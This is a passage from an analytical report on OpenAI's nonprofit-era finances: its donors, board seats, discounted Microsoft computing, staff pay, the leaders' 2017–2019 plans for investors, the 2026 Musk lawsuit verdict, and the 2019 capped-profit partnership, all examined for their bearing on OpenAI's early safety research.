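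In a reply to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) put Musk's gifts to the nonprofit at under $45 million in total and everyone else's at over $90 million. ProPublica's *Openai Inc* reproduces the figures from OpenAI's Form 990s, the tax returns on which American charities must report their income and spending each year. Gifts from 2016 to 2021 add up to $133.2 million, which fits OpenAI's account. That is about 13% of the $1 billion announced, and most of it arrived before the restructuring.

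| Millions of dollars | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts | 13.8 | 33.2 | 49.9 |
| Spending | 11.2 | 28.7 | 51.5 |
| Net assets at year end | 2.6 | 7.1 | 2.2 |

Fundraising in 2018 was weaker than the table suggests, because $20 million of that year's gifts was money that a donor had promised in 2017, according to Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, which gives the 2018 return line by line. New money came to about $30 million, while spending rose by 80%.

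Computing accounts for nearly all of that rise. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, according to EncycloReader, a copy of Wikipedia's text, and $30.6 million in 2018, or 59% of all spending, according to that year's return. Pay hardly changed, going from $15.8 million to $15.4 million. OpenAI's returns do not separate safety research from other work, but the early safety papers needed little computing. The computing for an Atari run in the 2017 paper on human preferences cost about $25, so very little of the new spending can have gone to similar work.

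OpenAI was still small beside its main rival. DeepMind spent $442 million in 2017, about 15 times as much.

At the end of 2018 OpenAI had $18.9 million in cash, enough for a little over four months at that year's rate of spending. It also reported $15.3 million of deferred revenue, which normally means money received for something not yet delivered. The form does not require OpenAI to disclose who paid it or why. It could be an ordinary grant with conditions attached, but without those details, any account of who had a claim on OpenAI just before the restructuring is incomplete.

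### Musk and the other donors

Musk was the largest early donor, though he has given different figures for his donations. He wrote in 2023 that he had donated $100 million but testified in 2026 to $38 million, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). The Tribune's *Musk never donated $100 mn to ChatGPT developer OpenAI* reports that TechCrunch reporters could trace only about $15 million to him in public filings. His sworn figure is the most believable of the three, since it includes rent he paid for OpenAI's offices and is consistent with OpenAI's figure of "less than $45 million".

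Musk co-chaired the board with Altman, and the emails show the founders asking him to approve salaries, publicity and the Microsoft contract. Bloomberg reports that he also helped Tesla, his car company, recruit the OpenAI scientist Andrej Karpathy, and told an executive at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that he had "no problem" with approaching people at OpenAI.

Musk's money also gave him leverage. In 2017, while the founders were arguing over a possible for-profit company, he stopped his quarterly gifts of $5 million. AIChief's *We are now hearing about the pause in quarterly donations* quotes an email by Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, saying that the funding was "on pause" until the founders agreed on "the right path moving forward". OpenAI says that Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs in the meantime. Musk's gifts carried no right to a return, but according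 to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, he thought that his share of any for-profit company should reflect what he had given.

This qualifies the statement that OpenAI had no investors expecting returns. It does not show that Musk wanted a return in 2015, and it reveals little about safety research. He often spoke about the dangers of AI, but in the February 2016 emails he was mostly worried about losing to DeepMind. He asked for "something significant in the next 6 to 9 months" that would impress talented researchers. Slow theoretical work on supervising future systems would not have met that request.

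Less is known about the others. YC Research, one of the nine named backers, never gave a dollar, according to the TechCrunch article *Elon Musk used to say he put $100M in* (2023). Altman lent OpenAI $3.75 million and later forgave the debt, as TechStory's *Elon Musk's OpenAI Funding Controversy* reports. In 2018 OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million and got half of it. The Verge Today's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026) lists the main donors that year:

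- Reid Hoffman's Aphorism Foundation
- Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, which pays for grants that Open Philanthropy recommends
- Gabe Newell, who runs the video game company Valve
- Fidelity Charitable, which passes on gifts from its clients
- Amazon Web Services
- Alameda Research, Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm

Amazon Web Services sells computing, so it stood to gain from the growth of AI whether or not OpenAI ever sold anything. Good Ventures paid for Open Philanthropy's grant, which came with a say in OpenAI's safety work. If the other donors asked for anything similar, neither they nor OpenAI seem to have announced it. When Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, heard in March 2018 about OpenAI's plans for a commercial arm, he wondered in an email whether the big donors knew. GeekWire quotes him saying he couldn't imagine that they had funded an open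 effort in order to build a closed, for-profit one. Scott was guessing at the donors' motives, but he had no obvious reason to flatter them.

### Open Philanthropy's seat on the board

Unlike the other donors, Open Philanthropy said publicly what it wanted. In March 2017 it recommended a grant of $30 million, paid at $10 million a year, for general support, which meant OpenAI could spend it on anything (Open Philanthropy, 2017). In return Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversaw its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, policy analysis and good basic research. OpenAI's tax filings list him as a director every year from 2017 to 2021.

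OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with a larger proposal. By then Amodei had been at OpenAI for about eight months and had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a list of accident problems, so the grant did not start OpenAI's safety research. It may well have helped that research grow, since the papers on human preferences, debate and amplification all came after it.

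Open Philanthropy thought AI might transform the world within 20 years. If so, it reasoned, safety research would have to happen inside the organizations building the most advanced systems, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind best fitted this description. A close relationship with one of them would raise the standing of safety work, create careers for people who wanted to do it, and help Open Philanthropy respond to whatever happened. It expected more from this partnership than from the research it would fund.

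Open Philanthropy acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing AI in general. It also disagreed with OpenAI's original emphasis on distributing AI as widely as possible, because some breakthroughs might need to stay secret to prevent misuse or accidents. OpenAI had since moved closer to that view, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement.

Amodei and Christiano, the two researchers at the centre of OpenAI's safety work, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this, and OpenAI's staff reviewed its account before publication. But its judgment that OpenAI was a leading laboratory rested largely on the views of its technical advisers, including Amodei and Christiano, so the safety researchers could influence the donor as easily as the donor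 could influence them.

Ben Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that OpenAI must have wanted Open Philanthropy's support as a sign that it was a serious safety organisation. It could hardly need the money, he reasoned, because the $30 million grant was only 3% of the announced $1 billion. By his count the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, and he feared that people deciding where to give would take it as an endorsement.

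Commenters on Hoffman's blog suggested other explanations. OpenAI might have valued Karnofsky's advice enough to give him a seat for nothing, and charged for it only so that it could refuse other organisations. Perhaps nobody else working on AI safety could absorb $30 million. One commenter doubted that anyone was treating the grant as proof that OpenAI took safety seriously, and Hoffman replied that he was worried about what people would think a year later. Another pointed out that OpenAI did not necessarily have the money it had been pledged, so $30 million might matter much more than a 3% share would.

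The filings support that last commenter. The grant equals about a quarter of all the gifts OpenAI reported from 2017 to 2019, and $10 million a year was about two thirds of OpenAI's pay bill in 2018. The $20 million that a donor promised in 2017 and paid in 2018 also matches what remained of Open Philanthropy's grant after its first year. The return does not name the donor, but if it was Open Philanthropy, its money made up 40% of OpenAI's gifts in 2018.

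So Hoffman's argument from the small size of the grant fails, but he had a second objection. If the money did matter, he said, Open Philanthropy was helping to expand an organisation that was making AI more dangerous, and it could have paid for safety research elsewhere. The spending figures partly support this objection, because general support in 2018 paid mainly for computers, which the safety team hardly needed. Whether the trade was worthwhile depends on what Karnofsky achieved on the board, which is hard to judge from outside.

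Whether OpenAI wanted money, advice or approval makes little difference to the commercial explanation of safety research, because any of the three would have given its managers a reason to keep a visible safety team. That reason was at least partly financial, since safety research could help a laboratory raise money. In 2017 the money came from a charity worried about catastrophe, not from a customer or an investor.

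### Cheap computing from Microsoft

In September 2016 Altman sent Musk the draft terms of a deal with Microsoft. OpenAI would pay $10 million over three years for computing on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, with a list price of $60 million. If it used less than $10 million worth, it would still owe the difference.

Microsoft wanted publicity and advice. Under the draft, OpenAI would:

- test three Microsoft products, including its deep learning toolkit CNTK, and suggest improvements
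- "evangelize" these products to researchers and developers, with Azure as its preferred public cloud
- announce the partnership at Microsoft's Ignite conference, with Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, appearing together
- issue a joint press release

OpenAI could decide whether to adopt the products. The terms gave Microsoft no share of OpenAI, no rights over its inventions and no say in its research.

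Musk replied, "This actually made me feel nauseous." He would let Microsoft donate spare computing time but wanted no contract or promotion. Altman said he had reacted the same way to the passage about promotion, and that Microsoft had already agreed to drop it. He had also hoped for donated time at first, but his team wanted to be certain the machines would be available. Four days later Musk's aide Sam Teller reported a revised offer. OpenAI would make a "good faith effort" at its own discretion, either side could leave at any time, and there would be no evangelizing. Musk accepted, provided Microsoft did not use the deal in its active messaging.

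Musk had removed OpenAI's obligation to promote Microsoft, but much of the promotion happened anyway. On 15 November, OpenAI (2016) announced that Azure would become its main cloud platform for deep learning, and praised the hardware. Microsoft published a post the same day titled *Choose Azure, like OpenAI did, to power your compute intensive workloads* (2016). OpenAI was also to give Microsoft feedback on Azure.

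PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all in on OpenAI now* reports from a trial exhibit that OpenAI paid $0.24 for an hour on a graphics processor, the kind of chip used to train AI systems, which was 79% below the list price of $1.15. Large customers seldom pay list prices, so the discount was probably worth less than its nominal $50 million, but it was still one of the biggest contributions to the nonprofit. The 2018 tax return does not list it among donated goods, which were mostly shares worth $5 million, so the totals for gifts leave out a substantial part of what kept OpenAI running.

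In August 2017 Altman asked Nadella about a project to beat professional players at Dota 2, which would need computing worth about $300 million at list prices, nine times OpenAI's gifts for the year. Microsoft's executives hesitated, and a few months later Altman proposed a partnership with Xbox, Microsoft's games business. According to a Microsoft email that Techyes (2026) quotes, he also made "an open offer to share their technology and IP [intellectual property]" in exchange for a larger subsidy. The nonprofit was prepared to trade its research results for computing more than a year before it announced any investors.

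For safety research, Microsoft's offer of discounted computing matters mostly as a sign that OpenAI's leaders were short of computing power. Microsoft had no evident interest in OpenAI's alignment papers, and the researchers could have run most of the experiments in them without a discount. The discount made large experiments in games easier, and the prospect of more computing gave managers a reason to choose projects that would help a cloud company promote its services. If the offer affected safety research at all, it probably did so by drawing money and attention away from it.

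### Salaries and other companies' shares

When Altman first suggested the project to Musk in May 2015, he imagined a nonprofit that would own the technology, while the people building it would get "startup-like compensation if it works".

By June he had changed the plan. Researchers would get a competitive salary and a stake in Y Combinator, the startup accelerator he ran, which holds shares in the young companies it trains. They could still become rich, but the money would be "uncorrelated to what they build", which he thought would remove some of the conflict of interest. A researcher who delayed a project over a safety problem would lose nothing on her Y Combinator shares.

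In November 2015, Musk objected to combining a nonprofit salary with Y Combinator stock, writing that it "muddies the alignment of incentives", and suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it. Two days later he accepted a version in which staff would receive a cash bonus that they could exchange for shares in Y Combinator or perhaps SpaceX, his rocket company.

Brockman described the resulting scheme in February 2016. The founding team received $275,000 a year and 0.25% of Y Combinator stock. New staff received $175,000 a year and an annual bonus of $125,000, in cash or in Y Combinator or SpaceX stock. He estimated that a bonus taken in Y Combinator stock would be worth about $750,000 when it could be sold eight years later. The bonus depended on a performance review and could be zero or well above $125,000.

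The review weakened Altman's principle. The value of each share had nothing to do with OpenAI, but the number a researcher received depended on what her managers thought of her work, and they could favour safety research or neglect it. Since OpenAI sold nothing, they had no sales to reward, and they most needed results that would attract other good researchers.

Staff also had reason to expect that success would bring them more money. The day after the launch in December 2015, while DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers, OpenAI raised each founding member's salary by $100,000. Brockman later told Musk that OpenAI had asked the founding members to ignore counteroffers and trust that "we'll take care of them", and had promised a financial commitment "as the lab becomes successful". The promise gave nobody a legal claim, but it tied their hopes to OpenAI's success, a link the Y Combinator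 stock was supposed to avoid.

Most of the researchers OpenAI hired could have earned more elsewhere. Brockman reported that Facebook was paying one candidate $800,000 a year, mostly in stock, and had verbally offered another researcher about $1.25 million. OpenAI paid more to the people it most wanted. Its 2016 tax return lists Ilya Sutskever's pay as $1.9 million, 17% of its spending that year. Many of the others accepted less, which is evidence that they cared about something besides money, but their motive could have been concern about safety, the wish to work with Sutskever, or both.

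Amodei earned $384,000 in 2018, the fifth-highest pay on that year's tax return and level with colleagues who worked on capabilities. OpenAI evidently did not treat its leading safety researcher as a public relations expense. But he was by then a research director with wider duties, so his salary doesn't show what OpenAI would pay for safety work alone.

### Which way the money pushed

| Source | What came with it | Likely effect on safety research |
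|---|---|---|
| Musk, $38 million | Joint chair of the board; the power to stop paying | Pressure for quick, impressive results |
| Open Philanthropy, $30 million | Board seat; shared oversight of safety and governance | More of it |
| Microsoft, up to $50 million off computing | Publicity and product feedback | Little direct effect; attention drawn to large experiments |
| Other donors | No published conditions | Unknown |
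| Staff pay | Stock in other companies; bonuses after review | Depended on what managers valued |

Open Philanthropy was the only funder that clearly asked for safety research, and it wanted more of it because it feared catastrophe, not because it had a product in mind. Microsoft and Musk had the motives closest to an investor's, and if they pushed OpenAI in any direction, it was towards bigger systems and faster results. If commercial interests drove OpenAI's early safety work, they did not do so through its funders.

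Donations were also running short. Gifts of this size could have funded safety research as cheap as the early papers for years, but they could not sustain the rest of OpenAI, and the safety researchers wanted to be where the most advanced systems were.

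## When did OpenAI's leaders start planning for investors?

By July 2017, twenty months before they announced OpenAI LP, OpenAI's leaders had decided that donations would not be enough. Musk, Brockman and Sutskever agreed that month that a for-profit company should come next. Their attempt to set one up collapsed within ten weeks, but the leaders kept looking for ways to take investment. Anyone at OpenAI who knew this could have been acting with future investors in mind for about half of the nonprofit period.

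Most of the evidence comes from the emails in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

### An option the founders passed over

The idea of forming a company came up before OpenAI launched. On 20 November 2015, Altman proposed a Delaware nonprofit that would need its board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity, and he wanted to include this rule in researchers' employment contracts. Musk objected to the proposal's use of Y Combinator stock and suggested an ordinary company alongside a nonprofit, but he didn't mention a return for himself.

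In its counterclaims against Musk, OpenAI (2025) stated that the founders were satisfied that a nonprofit would serve the mission "for the time being". OpenAI's lawyers chose that phrase almost ten years later, when it helped their client to present the nonprofit as provisional. In the published emails, nobody raises the organization's structure again until the summer of 2017. A researcher who joined in 2016 could hope for higher pay if the laboratory did well, but there was no plan for investors that could have motivated her.

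### The cost of computing

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that large clusters of machines were worth having but mattered less than powerful ideas. By 12 June 2017 he thought that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. Researchers had recently learned to use hundreds of processors on a single experiment, so a laboratory now needed 10 to 100 times more machines to compete. Each of OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 experiments used more than 1,000 processor cores, and Sutskever expected the full five-on-five game to need experiments at least ten times larger. He wanted ten times as many graphics processors within a month or two.

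He estimated the cost of this a month later, in an email titled "The business of building AGI". Expanding from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 would cost up to $12 million for the hardware and $5 to 6 million for running costs over the next year. Staff would grow from 55 to 200 by January 2020. Hardware spending would have to rise exponentially every year, though he believed that building AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion in hardware.

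Donors could have paid the first of these bills, which came to about half of the $33.2 million that OpenAI received in gifts in 2017. But $10 billion was about 300 times that year's gifts. In his private journal that November, Brockman wrote that OpenAI would need at most $150 million for 2018 and that more money would not yet make it faster. The founders wanted investors because of what they expected computing to cost later.

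Sutskever presented his list as what OpenAI needed to build *safe* AGI. It had four items: the best AI results each year, more graphics processors, more staff and a hardware advantage over everyone else. Safety research was not on the list, and work as cheap as the early safety papers did not need billions of dollars, so the pressure to find investors came from capabilities research.

### Ten weeks of negotiation

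The day after that email, Brockman met Musk to discuss merging with Cerebras, a start-up that designed AI chips. According to Brockman's notes, Musk said that a nonprofit had definitely been the right structure for OpenAI early on but might not be now, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. A week later Sutskever listed "Designing the for-profit structure" among the next tasks. On 21 July Brockman sent Musk a sequence in which OpenAI would be a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit doing research and hardware from 2018, and then a government project at some unknown date.

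The plan first looks serious at this point, because the leaders had agreed on it, had a starting year and were working on the details. When OpenAI's program beat top human players at one-on-one Dota 2 on 11 August, Musk called the win "the triggering event" for the next step.

The bargaining was mostly about control. Shivon Zilis, who acted as liaison between Musk and OpenAI, recorded on 28 August that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to raise between $200 million and $1 billion at the start and to set aside more shares for employees. Brockman leaned towards splitting the founders' shares equally, while Musk wanted 50 to 60% of the shares and the right to appoint four directors. Musk told the others that he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars, according to OpenAI (2024). On 15 September his wealth manager registered Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. as a public benefit corporation,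 which can have shareholders but also commits itself to a public purpose.

The negotiations fell apart on 20 September, when Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman, for himself and Brockman, that the proposed structure could leave Musk in sole control of AGI. He also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. He admitted that he and Brockman had let "the idea of financial return 2-3 years down the line" guide them, and had neglected control because they thought their shares were good enough. He compared this attitude to that of AI experts who dismiss safety because they do not really believe they will build AGI.

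The document that comes closest to proving that OpenAI's leaders anticipated investors is one in which two of its founders admitted, eighteen months before the restructuring, that the prospect of shares had affected their judgment. However, they were describing a negotiation over control, and neither of them was doing the safety research. The money took longer than two or three years to arrive, but Brockman told the court in 2026 that his stake was worth about $30 billion (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

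Musk replied that discussions were over and that he would not provide "free funding for you to create a startup". Two days later, Zilis reported that Brockman, Sutskever and Altman all wanted to continue as a nonprofit.

### What the staff heard in 2017

In the same report, Zilis passed on Altman's complaint that Brockman and Sutskever had distracted people by telling the whole team about the negotiations as they went along. By 22 September almost everyone had heard that the for-profit was off.

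So the researchers knew in the summer of 2017 that OpenAI might become a company, and the safety team presumably knew too. Amodei told Wiblin in an interview that July that he had no interest in getting rich from AGI. If he already knew of the plan, he was turning down wealth he might actually be offered, which makes the remark stronger evidence of his motives. The emails don't show whether he knew.

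Zilis also wrote that "Holden" was irked by the move to a for-profit and had perhaps offered more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman mentioned $100 million, but nobody had committed to it. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* takes "Holden" to be Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who shared oversight of OpenAI's safety work on the board. If that is right, a director who helped oversee safety research also wanted to keep investors out. That would be an odd position if OpenAI had intended its safety research to become a commercial project.

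### Brockman's journal

Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's journal before the trial and quoted from the entry for 6 November 2017. Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", their shorthand for the public benefit corporation. He also wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him. Musk's lawyers offered these lines as proof that the others had secretly planned a for-profit while letting him believe in the charity.

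In January 2026, OpenAI answered with longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out*. In these, Sutskever says earlier the same day that he could also be happy in a nonprofit, and Brockman follows the line about the b-corp by writing that it was not clear how they would get there. Brockman's first choice was a public benefit corporation with suitable controls, followed by a nonprofit with plenty of money, and then leaving to start something of their own. According to OpenAI, the worry about stealing concerned a proposal that Brockman and Sutskever never accepted, which would have committed them to the nonprofit on Musk's terms. OpenAI also maintains that they did not hide their preference from Musk.

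Two of the founders wanted a for-profit in November 2017, whichever side is right about honesty. Brockman refused to say they were committed to the nonprofit in case "three months later we're doing b-corp", so he thought the change could come soon. Six weeks earlier, the staff had heard that the idea had been dropped. For a while, OpenAI's leaders expected a change that most of their researchers had reason to think would not happen.

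### The token sale

By January 2018 the leaders had another plan, an initial coin offering (ICO), which raises money by selling newly created digital tokens to the public. They hoped to raise $10 billion, according to OpenAI, and the sale would have involved a for-profit subsidiary. Zilis later described the idea as an "instrument to purchase compute in advance", so buyers might have been paying for a claim on future computing.

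On 21 January Altman told Musk that he had spoken to some of the safety team and that they had "a lot of concerns" about the sale and its possible unintended effects. Altman planned to tell the whole staff the next day, ask them to keep it confidential, and invite their views.

This is the best evidence of what OpenAI's safety researchers knew. By January 2018, some of them knew that OpenAI was seeking billions from people who were not donors, and they objected. Altman did not record who they were or what effects they feared. People who hoped to get rich from OpenAI might have welcomed a $10 billion sale, although it is unclear whether staff would have gained anything from this one. Altman also went to the safety team before everyone else, either because their opinion mattered to him or because he expected them to be the hardest to persuade.

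Musk had at first agreed to the sale, according to OpenAI, but on 31 January he refused to support it because he thought OpenAI would lose its credibility. Brockman replied that this matched "the evolution of our own thinking". He did not explain what had changed their thinking, though the safety team may have influenced it.

### "The moral high ground"

Brockman replied that evening with a long memo about OpenAI's future. Musk had written that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and Brockman was trying to keep him involved. He reported that the people he and Sutskever had met had some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments". He wanted custom chips, a massive data centre and 900 staff by the end of 2020.

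Then he wrote, "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground", and gave four ways to keep it. OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit, because its duty was to humanity. It should put increasing effort into safety, and not offer the "fig leaf" that Musk had noticed elsewhere. It should give governments advice they could trust, since officials were said to mistrust what companies say. And it should be seen to provide public goods to other researchers.

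One can read this as a statement of belief. Brockman's reason for the safety work was "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", which doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of OpenAI. He also wanted OpenAI to adopt a "better red than dead" outlook. The Cold War slogan meant that living under communism was preferable to nuclear war, and Brockman used it to mean that OpenAI should lose the race to AGI rather than destroy the world by running it recklessly. Ten weeks later, OpenAI made a similar promise in its Charter, to stop competing with a safer project and help it instead.

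Other lines fit a colder reading, that safety was valuable because it helped OpenAI compete. Brockman called the moral high ground a tool, and the last of his four points was about how others would perceive OpenAI. He also wrote that OpenAI was losing people almost entirely over pay, so anything that made up for lower pay was valuable. Altman had seen the moral high ground help with recruiting on launch day in 2015, when recruits were telling him that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. Safety would not have been the only principle that the founders valued partly for its usefulness. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote that OpenAI could stop sharing its science as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes".

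The phrase "moral high ground" had come up four months earlier, in connection with investors. In OpenAI's published notes of a September 2017 call, Musk said that in moving away from a pure nonprofit they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground". Musk was also the reader Brockman most needed to please, and he cared about AI risk and despised token efforts. A private email is usually better evidence of belief than a press release, but Brockman's was partly a pitch to a donor.

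The two readings are compatible, because a commitment can be both sincere and useful. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a founder accepts the limits of a nonprofit to win trust, and that trust depends on the limits being real. An observer can tell how sincere the commitment was only when keeping it requires a sacrifice.

Staying a nonprofit became expensive almost immediately, and within eight weeks of the memo Altman was designing an investment. Safety research remained inexpensive in these years because it took a handful of people and very little computing, so its survival doesn't show whether OpenAI supported it out of conviction or for strategic reasons. The memo does show that OpenAI's management had a strategic reason to support safety work in January 2018, in addition to whatever they believed. It is much weaker evidence about the motives of Amodei and Christiano, who had no part in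 the exchange.

The search for investors might also have strengthened management's support for safety research before any investor had asked for it, though nobody states this in the emails. If nonprofit status and safety research were both ways of keeping the moral high ground, giving up nonprofit status would make safety research more valuable.

### Capped returns and a new partnership

By 25 March 2018 the token sale was off and Altman had a replacement plan. Zilis told Musk that four or five large companies were interested in investing, with returns capped at 50 times their money if OpenAI built something like a money-making AGI. She said the companies "seem willing just for access reasons", so they may have cared more about getting near the technology than about the payout. On 23 April she reported that Altman wanted to move on a first round within four to six weeks. Reid Hoffman, already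 a donor, would probably provide most of the money, which would go into an unusual kind of subsidiary.

OpenAI published its Charter between those two reports. Altman was by then talking to companies about investing, so the Charter's sentence about "needing to marshal substantial resources" was more than a general remark. OpenAI also promised in the Charter to minimise conflicts of interest "among our employees and stakeholders" while its leaders were working out how outsiders could hold a stake. A sceptic can say that the Charter prepared the public for investors, but OpenAI also used it to tell those investors, before they had put in any money, that humanity's interests would come ahead of theirs.

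OpenAI formed OpenAI, L.P. in Delaware on 19 September 2018, almost six months before the public announcement. OpenAI gave that date in its counterclaims against Musk. Musk's 2024 complaint, as reposted by HackerNoon, has the same date and adds that the partnership was originally called SummerSafe, L.P. The two sides agreed on little else, so the date is well supported.

Forming a partnership does not prove that staff had joined it or that money had arrived, but Altman's email to Musk of 17 December 2018 suggests that OpenAI at least expected some money. He wrote that OpenAI had enough for about two years, even with aggressive growth. The charity's own cash at the end of that month would have lasted a little over four months, so he must have been counting on another source, most likely the first round. The same email mentions a deal to move OpenAI's computing to Microsoft. On 6 March 2019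 he told Musk that Hoffman and Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist, had led the round, for which the cap on investors' returns had risen to 100 times their investment.

### The safety papers beside the plans

If July 2017 is the start of serious planning, OpenAI's main safety work divides as follows.

| Date | Planning for investors | Safety work | Before any serious for-profit plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
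| November 2015 | Musk prefers a company beside a nonprofit | | |
| June 2016 | | Five accident problems | Yes |
| June 2017 | Sutskever wants ten times the graphics processors | Learning from comparisons | Yes, by about a month |
| July to September 2017 | For-profit talks begin and collapse | | |
| January 2018 | Leaders consider a token sale, then drop it | | |
| March 2018 | Altman works on returns capped at 50 times | | |
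| April 2018 | Altman wants a first round within weeks | Charter | No |
| May 2018 | | Debate | No |
| September 2018 | OpenAI forms the partnership | | |
| October 2018 | | Amplification | No |
| February 2019 | | GPT-2 held back; call for social scientists | No |

Only two of the papers came before the plan, and both have authors from outside OpenAI. The three with only OpenAI authors all appeared after the leaders had started looking for investors. Judging by dates alone, every safety paper written entirely by OpenAI staff in the nonprofit years could have been written with investors in mind.

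But publication dates are a crude guide, because research takes months. The June 2017 paper reflects choices the researchers made well before anyone asked for 5,000 graphics processors. Their expectations also changed more than once. From late September 2017 until the token sale in January 2018, they had reason to think OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, and some of the thinking behind the debate paper may date from those months.

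80,000 Hours published its long interview with Christiano in October 2018, five months before the public heard about investors but about two weeks after OpenAI had formed the partnership. His account of his motives is detailed and has little to do with selling anything, but he gave it when people at OpenAI were already thinking about investors, and he had very likely heard about plans of this kind.

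After 2017, OpenAI's safety papers moved away from things that a company could sell. The 2017 paper had a working method and an estimate of its cost per game, while the later papers dealt with number puzzles, debates about handwritten digits and a proposal to hire social scientists. One would expect the opposite if the researchers had been adjusting their work to please future investors, so this is some evidence that the plan for investors had little effect on what they chose to study. With so few papers, the evidence is only suggestive. It also concerns the choice of topics and not the size of the team, which managers controlled and for which no yearly figures exist.

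### What the trial left undecided

Both Musk and OpenAI selected their exhibits to win a lawsuit, and the record has gaps at important points. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* contains nothing dated between 23 April and 17 December 2018, when OpenAI formed the partnership. In the December email, Altman told Musk that he would prefer not to discuss fundraising in writing. The passage after Brockman's three-stage plan of July 2017 is blacked out. Several of the most useful statements about staff come from Zilis's summaries, written for Musk, of what Altman had told her.

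The published copies differ on when Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. In the version OpenAI posted, his message has the same time stamp as Musk's angry reply. In the archive, he sent it the next morning, after Musk had said the offer was off the table.

The trial might have sorted some of this out, but it was decided on whether Musk had sued in time. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury deliberated for two hours and found that he had not. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding, AP reports. She dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, along with a claim that Microsoft had helped. The time limit was three years (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

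The jurors answered questions only about that time limit, according to The Decoder's reading of the verdict form. They did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had promised Musk a permanent nonprofit, or whether Brockman's journal is evidence of deceit. The American Bazaar reports that they concluded any harm to Musk had come before the deadline. The verdict therefore did not settle OpenAI's argument at trial that nobody had ever promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, or Musk's argument that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity.

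Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, and complained that he had lost on "a calendar technicality". Rogers had suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because the date by which he should have sued is a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer. Since the verdict rests on timing, an appeal would have to address that first. Even if Musk won the appeal, another court would probably still have to decide what the founders had promised one another.

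## What did the 2019 capped-profit structure change?

Until March 2019, nobody could hold a claim on OpenAI's profits. OpenAI LP gave investors and staff capped claims on future profits and left the nonprofit in control. These claims gave people at OpenAI a financial reason to want it to grow, and its leaders relied on the cap and the nonprofit's control to keep that incentive in check. In the early years, the cap did almost nothing to limit it.

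### Who controlled the partnership

In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business, while limited partners contribute money or work and share the profits without managing anything. OpenAI Nonprofit was the general partner, and the investors and employees were the limited partners. OpenAI described four protections for its mission in its March announcement.

- The partnership's first legal duty was to advance the aims of the Charter. Every investor and employee signed an agreement accepting this, even if it cost them some or all of their stake. The paperwork opened with this warning in a big purple box.
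- The charity's board controlled the partnership.
- Only a minority of directors could hold a stake at any one time.
- Only directors without a stake could vote when the interests of the limited partners might conflict with the mission, for example on whether to pay out profits.

The board had eight members, so no more than three could hold stakes. Three of the eight (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) worked for OpenAI. Altman has repeatedly said he has no direct stake, though he confirmed in court in 2026 that he has an indirect one through Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg. ProMarket, a publication on business and economics, notes that OpenAI defined an independent director narrowly, as one with no equity in the for-profit. A director without shares may still want a company to grow, perhaps because of friendships or business ties with its managers.

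The voting rule also left open who would decide that a conflict existed. Brockman and Sutskever mentioned payouts but did not explain whether the rule covered harder cases, such as releasing a profitable but risky system.

OpenAI wrote the duty to the Charter into its contracts. Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition that includes lawyers and former OpenAI employees, quotes a later operating agreement under which the mission would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Aestas (2023), the agreement for a company through which people invested in OpenAI, contains the same clause and a warning that OpenAI might never make a profit and could spend its cash on research instead. An investor who had signed this could hardly sue over a release the board delayed for safety reasons.

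The contracts protected OpenAI from its existing investors, but it would still want to please future ones because it expected to raise billions more. On 6 March 2019, Altman told Musk that he had tested the structure on possible investors for the next round and that "they seem to like it", according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Altman was already discussing a multi-billion-dollar investment.

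### The arithmetic of the cap

A simple formula captures how the profit cap worked. Let *s* be an investor's share of the profits, *P* the total profit available to distribute, *I* the amount invested and *m* the cap multiple. Then

$$\text{payout} = \min(s \times P,\; m \times I)$$

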